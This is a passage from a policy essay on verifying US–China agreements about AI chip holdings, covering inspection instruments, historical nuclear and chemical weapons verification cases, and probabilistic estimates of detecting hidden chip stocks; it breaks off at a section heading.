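In a 2009 exercise, both prototypes correctly recognised a radioactive stand-in for plutonium. The host supplied all the equipment used inside the facility, and the inspectors did not authenticate it. In 2012 the team tested the design on real plutonium in Scotland, but *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) still describes the design as a research tool. Checking that equipment is genuine and then guarding it against tampering proved slow and complicated.

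A second exercise, in 2010, showed that secrecy can make a good instrument ineffective. The British hosts withheld the building plans and would not explain how the warhead container was made, so the Norwegian inspectors could not tell whether the hosts were able to fool the detector. The inspectors left without a suitable inspection strategy.

Researchers also had no good answer to what they call the initialisation problem, which is how to know that the first sealed container holds a warhead. The problem is much easier to solve for chips, because inspectors can buy an H100 and compare it with the one in the server. They could not do that with a chip made only for the host's armed forces.

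All these trials took place between friendly countries. The U.S. Department of Energy (2017) notes that similar American and British trials depended on a 1958 agreement that lets the two allies exchange classified nuclear information. The United States and China have no comparable agreement.

### A chip counter, a camera and a power meter

The table applies the two demands to three instruments that an agreement on chips might use.

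| Instrument | What the inspecting state must know | What the host must know | Narrowest useful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counter | It counts real chips, and each one only once | It does not read the chips' data or map the network | Whether the count matches the declaration |
| Camera at an exit | The pictures are live and nobody can get round them | The pictures do not identify staff or unrelated equipment | Whether anyone has removed a server |
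| Power meter | It covers every cable and reads accurately | It does not record rapid changes in power | Whether the day's total is in the agreed range |

A chip counter could be a small computer that requests an ID from every chip in a hall. The two sides could build it together and have it show only a match or a mismatch. But even a counter that neither side has tampered with can receive false replies, for example from a machine that replies on behalf of chips stored elsewhere, so inspectors would still have to open some servers.

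Yes-or-no answers also reveal more if the inspectors can change the question. They could find a hall's exact chip count, up to 100,000, in 17 questions by asking whether it has more than 50,000 chips, then, if not, more than 25,000, and so on. The two sides should therefore fix the question in advance, though doing so matters less at a site whose chip count is already declared.

Cameras are harder to restrict, because software that recognises a server in a picture is much more complicated than a radiation test. The parties could lock the recordings in a box that neither can open alone, and look at them only if a count fails. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft open to correction by engineers, suggests sensors that send the inspecting state only an alarm. Such a sensor would also need to send a regular signal to show it was still working.

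Even a tiny signal could in theory reveal the location of a secret base. About 30 bits are enough to identify one 100-metre square in a country the size of China, so a rigged sensor that sent one bit a day could transmit its position in a month. The host can prevent this by fixing when the sensor sends its signal and what a normal signal contains. The sensor could then send a hidden message only by raising false alarms, which the host would notice.

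A power meter is the easiest of the three to trust. Each side can fit its own meter to the same cable, compare readings, and test both meters with a heater of known power. The working draft applies the same principle to more complicated equipment. It assumes that neither state will ever trust a processor made by the other, so each uses its own and they compare results. If the results differ, however, the parties know that one device is wrong but not which one.

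Faults would be common in a large system. If 200 sites each sent one reading a day and one reading in 10,000 were wrong, there would be about seven false alarms a year. According to the draft, a cheat could blame a real violation on a malfunction, but treating every malfunction as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. The parties would need to agree on how to investigate alarms before the first one occurred.

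### Inspectors, registries and chipmakers

Hosts can control what inspectors carry more easily than what they remember. In the 2009 exercise, the hosts checked the inspectors' backgrounds, took their phones and watches, gave them numbered notepads and read the notes afterwards. An inspector could still remember the layout of a building or recognise a member of staff. The working draft suggests using teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another. That would also reassure the inspecting state, which has to worry that the host might bribe an inspector.

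If both governments hold copies of the chip registry, neither can quietly rewrite an old entry. Cryptography might also let a host prove that the entries in a sealed list add up to its declared total without showing where the chips are. An article in Lawfare describes the general method, in which one party runs agreed code on its private data and proves to the other that the result is valid. Chinese researchers are interested in similar techniques. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, on Tsinghua University's website, Dong argues that AI developers need not be the only ones who hold the records of what their systems did.

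Such a proof covers only the data that the host has entered, so it would not reveal chips missing from the list.

Chipmakers are a weak point because each answers to one of the rivals. The working draft assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its domestic companies cheat together. Chinese officials already suspect backdoors in Nvidia's chips. A successful export-control programme would give them no new reason to trust an American tracking system, because export controls have to satisfy only the American government. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) still expects these controls to provide practice for later AI agreements, and it rates checks that estimate a chip's location from its response time as non-invasive.

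Even a neutral agency that reported only whether each state had complied would need both states to believe it was competent and impartial, as *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out. Iraq had reason to doubt inspectors' impartiality in the 1990s, when the CIA infiltrated international inspection teams there and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

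### Why monitoring can prevent an agreement

Coe and Vaynman argue that this kind of danger explains why arms control is so rare. A state will keep a promise not to arm only if its rival has a good enough chance of catching it cheating, but the access the rival needs to detect cheating may also reveal how to attack. They call this the transparency–security trade-off and model it mathematically.

Suppose a state considers cheating for one short period. Let λ be the chance that it succeeds in that time, k the cost, G the gain from success and R the reward it would lose if its rival found out. Let τ be the chance that monitoring reveals the attempt. If the period is short enough to ignore the difference between present and future gains, the state keeps its promise when

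[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × R ≥ λ × G − k

The expression in brackets is the chance of losing the reward. In the model, everyone learns of a successful attempt immediately, and monitoring may reveal an unsuccessful one. With invented values of λ = 0.1, k = 1 and R = 10, the detection chance must be at least one in three for a gain of 50 and two in three for a gain of 80.

Greater openness raises τ, but it also improves the rival's prospects in a war or an arms race. Past a certain level, the rival would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. A deal is possible only if less openness than that is enough to deter cheating. In the model, if inspections gave nothing away, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

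The model is probably too optimistic about AI, because a secret AI project might succeed without a rival state knowing, whereas a new warship becomes visible sooner or later. The chance of losing the reward would then depend more on monitoring.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War. Iraq had suspended its banned programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that protected him. American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspections because they would show how low its stocks had fallen. The naval treaties of the period avoided the trade-off because battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them.

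The 1987 missile treaty shows that negotiators can sometimes reduce the trade-off. American officials first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. They later devised a factory-gate sensor that showed whether a missile was banned without revealing technical details of permitted missiles.

The evidence is less clear on how far the trade-off is a fixed obstacle. Soviet leaders dropped their opposition to inspections partly because they decided that their generals were hiding waste and incompetence. They now saw less risk in inspections, although much of what inspectors might see was the same as before. Domestic politics therefore seems to have had its own effect, although Coe and Vaynman treat it mainly as a result of the trade-off.

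AI chips are a difficult case by these criteria. They are small, easy to move and identical in civilian and military use, so inspectors have to look closely and in many places. But most American chips are in company buildings with few military secrets. Close inspection would expose far more at an intelligence agency than at an ordinary commercial data centre. A count could also embarrass the inspected state, as the Admiralty feared, by revealing that it had far less computing power than its rival thought.

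### When a declaration is a list of targets

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that rival states deter each other from trying to dominate AI by threatening to sabotage any attempt. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

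The other side's declaration would be very useful to a government planning such sabotage, because it gives the address of each site and shows which ones hold the most chips. If both countries were equally exposed, the exchange might even strengthen deterrence, since each would know that the other could strike back. But if one country keeps half its chips at five sites and the other spreads half across 50, the exchange exposes the first country more, because its rival has far fewer sites to sabotage.

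Epoch AI's public database already gives the locations of dozens of large sites, so a declaration of the largest commercial data centres would mainly add exact chip counts and types. Declaring small and military sites might reveal some that the rival didn't know about. An address also stays useful for a long time, because a state may need a year or two to build another large data centre, even though it can move its chips in weeks.

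The threat of sabotage gives a government a reason to leave some chips off its declaration as a reserve, even if it has no plan to break any limit on their use. Inspectors who found the reserve could not easily tell it from a secret project, and the host's refusal to open other sites would look like guilt, as Iraq's refusals did. If states want both sabotage as a deterrent and complete declarations, they will have to protect the addresses of declared sites, for instance with the sealed lists that Harack and colleagues propose.

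### Do the problems feed one another?

Satellites and sensors can replace some inspectors, but *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that better technology does not always help, because a tool that improves monitoring may also improve espionage. Mark Daley goes further in *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks, August 2026), claiming that in AI the familiar problems of verification compound one another, so that progress on one can make another worse.

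For example, the United States and China might agree to declare large training runs in advance. To check a run, inspectors may ask about the chips, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and the network traffic. The answers could also show how quickly the host country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. If the host filters the data, some doubt about compliance remains, and opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access. AI helps inspectors spot forbidden runs, but it also helps them extract secrets from harmless-looking reports, including ones they stored years earlier.

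Daley's answer is "filterability", meaning that the monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the host should be able to check what inspectors have collected, kept and passed on. He considers this unproven against a hostile state. Engineers are trying to develop suitable equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, describes a device that would capture a data centre's network traffic for later checks.

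An agreement that only counts chips needs none of this traffic. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that an inspector standing beside a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. A count also gives a rival much less data to analyse. One visit a year to each of 200 sites produces 200 totals, whereas hourly logs from a million chips would produce nearly 9 billion entries a year. A rival could still use the totals to see how fast each site was growing, but would learn little about the work done there.

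Daley's argument applies much more strongly to the search for undeclared chips. Company records would make the ledger more precise, but they also list prices, customers and suppliers. Because satellites miss small data centres, inspectors would have to rely more on informants or ask to enter factories and hospitals, which may hold secrets unrelated to AI. Inspectors would need to enter more of these places if the threshold quantity were lower.

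Progress on one problem can also ease another. According to Coe and Vaynman, American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a freeze in 1964 but succeeded later in SALT I because satellites had improved enough to replace inspections. Daley is right that the problems can make each other worse, but whether they do depends on the instrument. If better satellite images resolve suspicions about a warehouse, the host is spared a visit, while a more detailed electricity record may expose a secret that the visit would have missed.

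### A joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers

The Safe AI Forum, an organisation that brings Chinese and Western AI experts together, published the survey by Shih and colleagues on 24 November 2026. Its twelve authors, in alphabetical order, are Jeffrey Ding, Jona Glade, Lu Chuanying, Sören Mindermann, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Sabrina Shih, Saad Siddiqui, Song Yuxin, José Jaime Villalobos, Wang Dong, Christoph Winter and Zhang Xueyu. Some had worked on the subject before, including Siddiqui and Mindermann, who contributed to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025).

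The survey describes three complementary approaches governments could use to turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that others can check. For chip holdings, an approach based on oversight could use audits and inspections, one based on proof could use cryptographic evidence about a sealed list, and one based on infrastructure could use evidence from the chips and buildings themselves.

Its abstract does not mention undeclared chips. Checking specific claims is much better suited to showing that a declaration is correct than that it is complete, since no single visit, proof or device could confirm that a country has no other chips.

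The survey's interest in research that both countries can trust is more directly useful. The British and Norwegian experience suggests that each side is more likely to trust an instrument it helped to design. A power meter or chip counter would be a sensible first project, because engineers could build and test one on commercial chips without entering a military site. Washington's AI talks with Beijing could support this work, and IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use them to prepare verification measures.

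Joint research on finding hidden data centres would be much harder to arrange. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns that verification research could guide evaders. Two governments can safely show each other how a power meter works, but a government that explained how it searches for secret sites would help its rival hide them.

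## How past regimes fared at finding undeclared weapons and materials

Inspectors have not yet had to judge whether a government's list of AI chips is complete, but they have had to do so for declarations of nuclear material and chemical weapons. Their results are the best evidence of what inspection can do against a government that lies. In the best-known cases, South Africa cooperated and North Korea refused access. Iraq's secrets came out after it lost a war, and many of Syria's came out only after its government fell. The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme under a treaty that provided for no inspections.

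### Iraq before 1991

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them. It declared its research reactors and their fuel, and IAEA inspectors who visited about twice a year found the fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly learning to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235, the form used in bombs. Some of this work took place at the research centre the inspectors visited, in buildings that routine inspections didn't cover.

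Inspectors found Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme because Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave them the right to go anywhere. A defector described the uranium enrichment work. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying away the enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

Inspectors learned far more from documents. According to FAS, an American research group, a large cache they obtained in September and October 1991 gave a comprehensive picture of much of Iraq's programme. Iraq took most of the papers back by force, held them for about six hours, and later admitted removing some. In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over many more documents and admitted to a rushed plan to make a bomb from the reactor fuel that inspectors had been counting.

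Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate reported in *Iraq's fulfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687 (1991)* (1997) that 34 IAEA teams carried out 573 inspections and spent 5,057 person-days in Iraq between May 1991 and July 1997. Iraq claimed that year that five remaining questions needed no further work, but IAEA (1997) replied that Iraq had given no basis for the claim.

In 1998 the IAEA reported no significant discrepancies between Iraq's final declaration and what inspectors had learned. It also warned that some uncertainty was inevitable when checking a whole country for things that are easy to hide. A later IAEA report said the agency had found no sign that Iraq could still produce weapon-usable material "in amounts of any practical significance", which is, in effect, a threshold quantity. The remaining doubt left room for American and British leaders to cite a revived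 nuclear programme as a reason to invade in 2003. Their own search teams found no such programme.

The Iraqi case also led governments to change the rules for other states. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that the IAEA's standard agreements were meant to check known facilities, not to detect secret ones. In the 1990s governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, a supplement that each state can choose to adopt. Under it, inspectors can much more easily visit undeclared places, interview people and wipe surfaces for particles of nuclear material. More than half of the treaty's non-nuclear members have adopted it, but many have not. No treaty obliges national intelligence services to tell the IAEA what they know about secret sites.

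### North Korea's 90 grams

In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel, in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors checked this claim by taking samples from its equipment and waste.

Plutonium contains a natural clock. One of its forms, plutonium-241, has a half-life of about 14.3 years and turns into americium-241. Separating plutonium from spent fuel removes the americium, so the clock restarts. After t years the ratio of americium to remaining plutonium-241 is

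R = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is about 5% one year after plutonium is separated and 16% after three. The samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. It therefore probably had more than it had declared, but inspectors could not tell from the samples how much more.

American satellite images showed two places where North Korea seemed to have hidden nuclear waste, which might have revealed how much plutonium it had produced. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to both. North Korea refused and the next month announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1994 it unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of how the reactor had run. American intelligence thought the undeclared plutonium might be enough for one or two bombs.

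Inspectors discovered in less than a year that North Korea's nuclear declaration was wrong. More than three decades later, nobody outside the country knows by how much, and North Korea has tested nuclear weapons since 2006.

### South Africa's dismantled weapons

South Africa built and dismantled its nuclear weapons in secret. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes six completed devices and the uranium core of a seventh. Technicians had melted down the uranium and returned it to the civilian atomic energy corporation by 6 September 1991, ten days before the country's inspection agreement took effect. South Africa then declared the material but did not disclose that it came from a weapons programme.

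SIPRI (2020), a Swedish research institute, notes that most analysts had assumed for years that the secret programme existed. The first official hint of it was the hundreds of kilograms of weapon-grade uranium listed in the declaration.

Inspectors had to find out whether South Africa's enrichment plants had made more enriched uranium than the country declared. They had unusually good records. The rules required operators to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. Officials also supplied electricity data from 1980 onwards for the plant that had made the weapon material.

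The inspectors drew up a material balance for uranium-235. If F is the uranium that went into a plant, P the enriched product, D the depleted uranium left over, and x the share of uranium-235 in each, then

F × x_F = P × x_P + D × x_D

The two sides of the uranium-235 balance did not match, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). A likely reason was that the plant's managers had measured the depleted uranium carelessly because it was worth so little. In 100 tonnes of depleted uranium, an error of 0.025 percentage points in the share of uranium-235 shifts the balance by 25 kilograms, which the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

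Inspectors made four more visits and examined many thousands of records, including reports on chemical losses specific to the plant. By September 1993 they had greatly reduced the discrepancy and found it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant could have made only about as much highly enriched uranium as South Africa had declared. A mismatch at a second plant, which made reactor fuel, remained unresolved. South Africa had also withheld shipping documents to protect its foreign suppliers. It had kept no record of the natural and depleted uranium it transferred to the weapons programme, because officials regarded it as ordinary metal.

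Inspectors can miss signs of a weapons programme even at a site they visit. In 1992 they went to Vastrap, a military target range in South Africa's Kalahari desert. They saw a metal shed that the air force said it used for storage and as a workshop, and reported no evidence of nuclear testing. No test had taken place there, but South Africa had dug two shafts for one in the 1970s. Inspectors learned of the shafts only after President de Klerk announced the former nuclear weapons programme in March 1993, six months after their report.

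### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus. According to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*, an international operation removed 1,308 tonnes of chemical agents. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

Syria had amended its chemical weapons declaration 17 times by 2021, according to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). Inspectors from the OPCW, which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, had raised 26 issues about the declaration since 2014 and resolved only seven by May 2026. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) describes the rest as involving large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria may never have declared.

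After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW now suspects more than 100 others. Between March 2025 and May 2026, its teams visited over 20 locations, interviewed former weapons experts and took 19 samples. Samples from deteriorating buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents.

In May 2026 inspectors found undeclared bombs and rockets in Syria. Arab 48's *سورية* (2026) reports that Syria's mission to the OPCW counted 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions, of the types that Assad's forces had used in attacks in 2017 and 2013. In June Syria added a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a nerve-agent ingredient to its declaration, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*. In August inspectors verified that 42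 of the bombs had been destroyed.

The search in Syria continues. In early November an OPCW team identified more equipment that had probably served to produce or use chemical weapons, according to *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة*, a report from the Syrian state news agency, SANA. The new government has handed over more than 100,000 documents, but its foreign minister says Assad's officials hid or destroyed others, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Even though the new government is cooperating, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after officials had reported them to the OPCW.

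Inspectors had known for more than a decade, from contradictions in the paperwork, that something was missing, but they could not locate it until the people who controlled the sites changed. The finds did not convince everyone. Russia's delegate to the UN Security Council questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame, according to UN News' *Syria*.

### The Soviet biological programme

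The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. A member that suspects another of a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government expanded its programme after signing. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise.

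In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. The best evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992. British and American teams visited several civilian sites in the early 1990s, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories, and the United States still accuses it of having a biological weapons programme.

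This record is discouraging for anyone relying on leaks. Former insiders have put the programme's staff in the tens of thousands. If 30,000 people worked on it for the 14 years from 1975 to 1989 and one provided decisive evidence, the yearly chance per person was about 0.00024%, roughly an eighth of the most pessimistic rate assumed earlier for a hidden data centre. The comparison is rough, because many employees knew little about the weapons and Western intelligence services may have had other informants they never revealed.

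### Baker's review of the nuclear record

Baker examined three kinds of nuclear agreement: agreements to stop states from acquiring weapons, agreements to limit American and Soviet or Russian weapons, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest widely used verification system for each kind has had no known major failure. These systems detected the few known attempts at a serious violation, such as developing a banned missile.

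Early IAEA safeguards did much worse. They concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Baker adds that the programmes behind these undeclared facilities were either abandoned or exposed before they produced a weapon, though Iraq came close.

The two records differ partly because of inspection rights and partly because of what each side was looking for. Missile bases are much easier to spot from above than secret enrichment work. A few hidden missiles would also hardly have changed the balance between the United States and the Soviet Union, which each had thousands of warheads, whereas a single hidden bomb would have greatly changed Iraq's military position. Verifying a relative threshold for chips would therefore be more like verifying the bilateral treaties, and verifying a low absolute threshold would be more like the early IAEA's task.

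"No known major failure" is also a modest claim when there have been so few attempts. If inspectors had caught four out of four, the true chance of missing one could still be as high as 53%, at the 95% confidence level. The record also leaves out any violations that nobody discovered.

Baker nevertheless draws a fairly hopeful lesson for AI. He considers rules on training large models, checked by mechanisms built into the chips, and concludes that good preparation would reduce the main difficulties to ones that nuclear arms control has managed. He recommends starting with a limited system that governments can strengthen quickly, because every strong nuclear system replaced a weaker one. This advice is sensible for chips that inspectors can reach but less helpful for hidden stocks. The IAEA also strengthened its system only after a near-disaster.

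### What helped the inspectors

Cooperation made the greatest difference. Inspectors in South Africa reached a conclusion about the weapon material within two years, and those in Syria found undeclared munitions 14 months after the new government first let them in. But this cooperation came from governments that had given up their weapons or overthrown the people who hid them. An agreement between two rivals can require access, but it can't make either government want its own secrets found.

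Old records helped inspectors because the people who wrote them did not expect an audit. A technician who noted a plant's electricity use in 1981 had no reason to make the figure fit a declaration ten years later. This is also a reason to start the chip ledger in 2022, provided somebody preserves the records from that time. South Africa destroyed most of its classified weapons documents before inspectors knew about the programme, and any government could likewise destroy chip purchase orders.

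A detailed declaration also gives a dishonest state more details to keep consistent. Baker cites an IAEA investigation into a suspected secret reactor in Syria. Syria said it had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral, to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the purpose listed in shipping documents was filtering acid. Syria also stopped the deliveries after the suspected reactor building was destroyed.

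Inspectors in North Korea learned from physical traces that the country's declaration was false, and defectors revealed the same about Iraq's and the Soviet Union's. Inspectors still could not establish the full extent of the North Korean and Soviet programmes, because they could not enter the places that mattered. In Iraq after 1991 they could, and they eventually accounted for nearly everything. Inspectors gain much more from having both evidence of a gap and the right to follow it up than from having either alone.

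### Chips compared with nuclear and chemical materials

Baker points out that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and radioactive. AI chips differ from them, and from chemical weapons, in ways that help both sides.

| Property | Nuclear and chemical materials | AI chips | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | Particles and residues can last for years | None after removal | Hider |
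| Quantity | Often kilograms or tonnes | Millions of units | Hider |
| Civilian use | Reactor fuel, medicine, industry | Ordinary computing for companies of every kind | Hider |
| Production | Many countries can make some of them | A few advanced plants | Searcher |
| Identity | Bulk material has no serial number | Each chip can carry one | Searcher |
| Operation | A stored weapon needs little support | A working chip needs power and cooling | Searcher |
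| Ageing | Plutonium lasts for millennia, but sarin decays | Chips fail or fall behind within years | Depends on the threshold |

The hider's most serious advantage is that chips leave no traces once they are moved. Buried barrels in Syria still held evidence of what they had contained, but laboratory analysis cannot show how many chips an empty hall once held.

Heat is the nearest substitute. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centres because the heat is hard to mask, though they accept that a state might hide the cooling. But only working chips give off heat, so a government could keep a reserve of unpowered chips in a warehouse and start using them in a crisis. The harm would be limited while the chips did no computing, but the declaration would still be false.

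Civilian use also makes trade data harder to search. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a surge in chip imports far beyond the needs of declared facilities would be a warning sign. This works well for a material with few buyers, but when companies legally buy millions of chips a year, ordinary changes in demand would hide an extra 10,000.

Serial numbers make undeclared chips easier to trace than undeclared uranium, which needs laboratory work to suggest where it came from. If inspectors find a chip with its serial number intact, they can ask the maker who bought it and what else was in the shipment. This might lead them to thousands more chips, although resale through shell companies could prevent them from tracing the rest.

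Production in a few plants helps inspectors just as much, but only with new chips. For chips already in circulation, inspectors would have to work backwards from old records, as they did in South Africa. That task would be harder with chips because South Africa had only two enrichment plants to audit, while existing AI chips have at least thousands of owners, some of whom bought from smugglers.

The effect of ageing is harder to judge. Suppose a state hides 100,000 H100-equivalents and 5% fail each year, leaving about 77,000 after five years. If the world's legal stock doubled every year in that time, the hidden chips would fall to about a fortieth of their original share, and under a relative threshold the violation would nearly disappear. But if algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, the surviving chips could achieve about 190 times as much as the full stock could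 at the start, so under an absolute threshold the violation would become more dangerous despite the failures.

A state hiding chips also needs less time than one hiding weapons. Finding Syria's undeclared bombs removed a danger even after more than 12 years. But a state that finished a secret training run could copy the model onto ordinary storage drives, and inspectors who found the chips two years later would be too late to stop the state from using the model.

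The historical evidence is therefore most encouraging for large, permanent data centres, which resemble missile bases in their size and need for support. A few hundred chips in an ordinary building are more like the 79 munitions found in Syria, which stayed hidden for years from an agency that knew Syria's declaration was wrong.

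## Combining the evidence and deciding how much doubt to accept

Inspectors in Syria had contradictions to pursue, but a state might check its rival's chips for a year and find nothing wrong. Its leaders would then have to decide whether the rival was complying or the inspectors had missed something.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, can help them. Let s be their suspicion before the checks, m the chance that all the checks together miss a hidden stock, and h the chance that the checks stay silent when there is none. After silence, the suspicion becomes

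s × m / [s × m + (1 − s) × h]

Suppose American officials see a 20% chance that China is hiding a stock above the threshold quantity. Suppose also that the checks would miss such a stock 10% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time if there were none. In 1,000 such cases, China would be hiding a stock in 200, and the checks would miss 20 of them. In the other 800 cases, the checks would correctly raise no alarm in 760. China would therefore be cheating in only 20 of the 780 cases without an alarm, so a check that raises no alarm lowers the probability of cheating from 20% to about 2.6%.

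Verification can work even if no single check is very good. If satellites miss the stock 40% of the time, informants 50%, and the ledger and inspections together 50%, and their failures are unrelated, all of them miss it 10% of the time.

People who start with different suspicions will still disagree after seeing the same evidence. If verification found no sign of cheating, someone who had put the chance of cheating at 50% would lower it to almost 10%, and someone who had put it at 5% would lower it to about 0.6%. An American treaty needs the votes of 67 senators, so the doubts of fairly sceptical senators may matter more than the intelligence services' best estimate.

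### When one agency runs the deception

A single agency in the host state might choose the building, disguise its cooling, vet the staff and falsify the purchase records. The checks would then tend to fail together, and multiplying their individual miss rates would understate the chance of missing a hidden stock. In the extreme case, anything that fools the satellites also fools every other check. The chance of missing the stock is then 40%, the same as for the best single check, even though each check is as accurate on its own as before. Finding nothing then lowers the probability of a hidden stock only to 9.5%.

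An agency that had studied every verification method might evade detection even more often. If it could escape all the checks 80% of the time, finding nothing would lower the estimated probability of cheating only to 17%, barely below the starting estimate.

The inspecting state can't measure this overlap, but it can choose sources of evidence that no single agency controls. For example, if it already has Chinese customs forms, a South Korean company's records of memory sales add much more than Chinese electricity bills do.

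Repeating the checks also helps less than the formula implies. A second year in which the checks found nothing would reduce the suspicion from 2.6% to about 0.3% if the two years were independent. But a stock that satellites missed last year is probably still in the same building, so they may miss it again for the same reason.

### Four sizes of hidden stock

The table repeats the calculation for four sizes of stock hidden in China. The chances of missing each stock are judgements based on the evidence for each check, and the two middle ones could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points. They assume that one agency hides the stock for three years, and that inspectors can see company records and make a few challenge inspections a year. Every row starts with a 20% chance that the host is hiding the stock, and assumes a 95% chance that the checks raise no alarm if the host is honest. The shares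 are fractions of Epoch AI's world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world stock | Check bearing most weight | Chance that all checks miss it (judgement) | Suspicion after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.005% | Tracking of new chips, to stop the stock forming | 95% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | Satellite search, followed by a visit | 70% | 16% |
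| 100,000 | 0.5% | Insiders and intelligence services | 30% | 7% |
| 1 million | 5% | The ledger | 5% | 1.3% |

Checks that find nothing are no evidence against 1,000 hidden chips, because a cheating host would pass them as often as an honest one. The starting suspicion is also too low for a number this small. So many chips have been smuggled that any list Beijing could write today would almost certainly omit at least 1,000. Inspectors can do little about those chips except prevent more from being hidden.

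A stock of 10,000 would fill one site close to the smallest that satellites can identify, and the host would try to disguise it. With 100,000, the host has to choose between one very large site and about a dozen smaller ones that more people know about. Human sources are therefore given the most weight in that row, though a single 100-megawatt site might well appear in satellite images first.

A hidden stock of a million chips would be more than half of China's estimated holdings, so a ledger based on company records should reveal it. The same number would be only about 7% of the chips in the United States, and an American ledger with the same percentage error would reliably reveal a shortfall only above about 2 million. Chinese officials would therefore need to rely more on satellites and published permits to find a million hidden American chips.

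Ordinary phones and home computers can stay out of the table because no government could secretly use enough of them to train a leading model. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate from *AI 2040: Plan A* that training one such model would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers.

### How soon is soon enough?

Arms-control negotiators have long accepted that some cheating may go unnoticed. In 1979 Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, defended the SALT II missile treaty to senators by explaining what he meant by "adequate" verification. It had to reveal any cheating large enough to pose a significant risk, and do so in time for a sufficient response. In other words,

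time to find the stock + time to respond < time the stock needs to yield an advantage

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take nine and a half months on 10,000 H100s, 29 days on 100,000, and about three days on a million. A yearly exchange of lists would be too slow in all three cases.

Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance of finding a given stock each year. Their chance of finding it during a 29-day training run is less than 2%. If the host needs ten years to gain an advantage, the inspectors have an 89% chance of finding the stock in that time, or 87% if they must find it a year earlier to allow time for a response. This assumes that the chance stays at 20% each year even after earlier searches have failed, which is too optimistic for a well-hidden site.

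A slow search can therefore be adequate when the danger is a gradual change in the balance of power, but not when it is a single training run. In that case, the parties would have to prevent the host from assembling the stock.

Under a less ambitious agreement, states would only warn each other by declaring large training runs in advance, an idea Mark Daley considers in War on the Rocks. He thinks both sides might want this if neither expects a small lead to last and the harm from a sudden scramble to catch up would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. A government that expects its lead to become permanent would have little reason to give warning. An agreement only to count chips is similar, and a hidden stock would do less damage to it because neither side would have given up any chips in return for the other's promise.

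### Three inspections or seven

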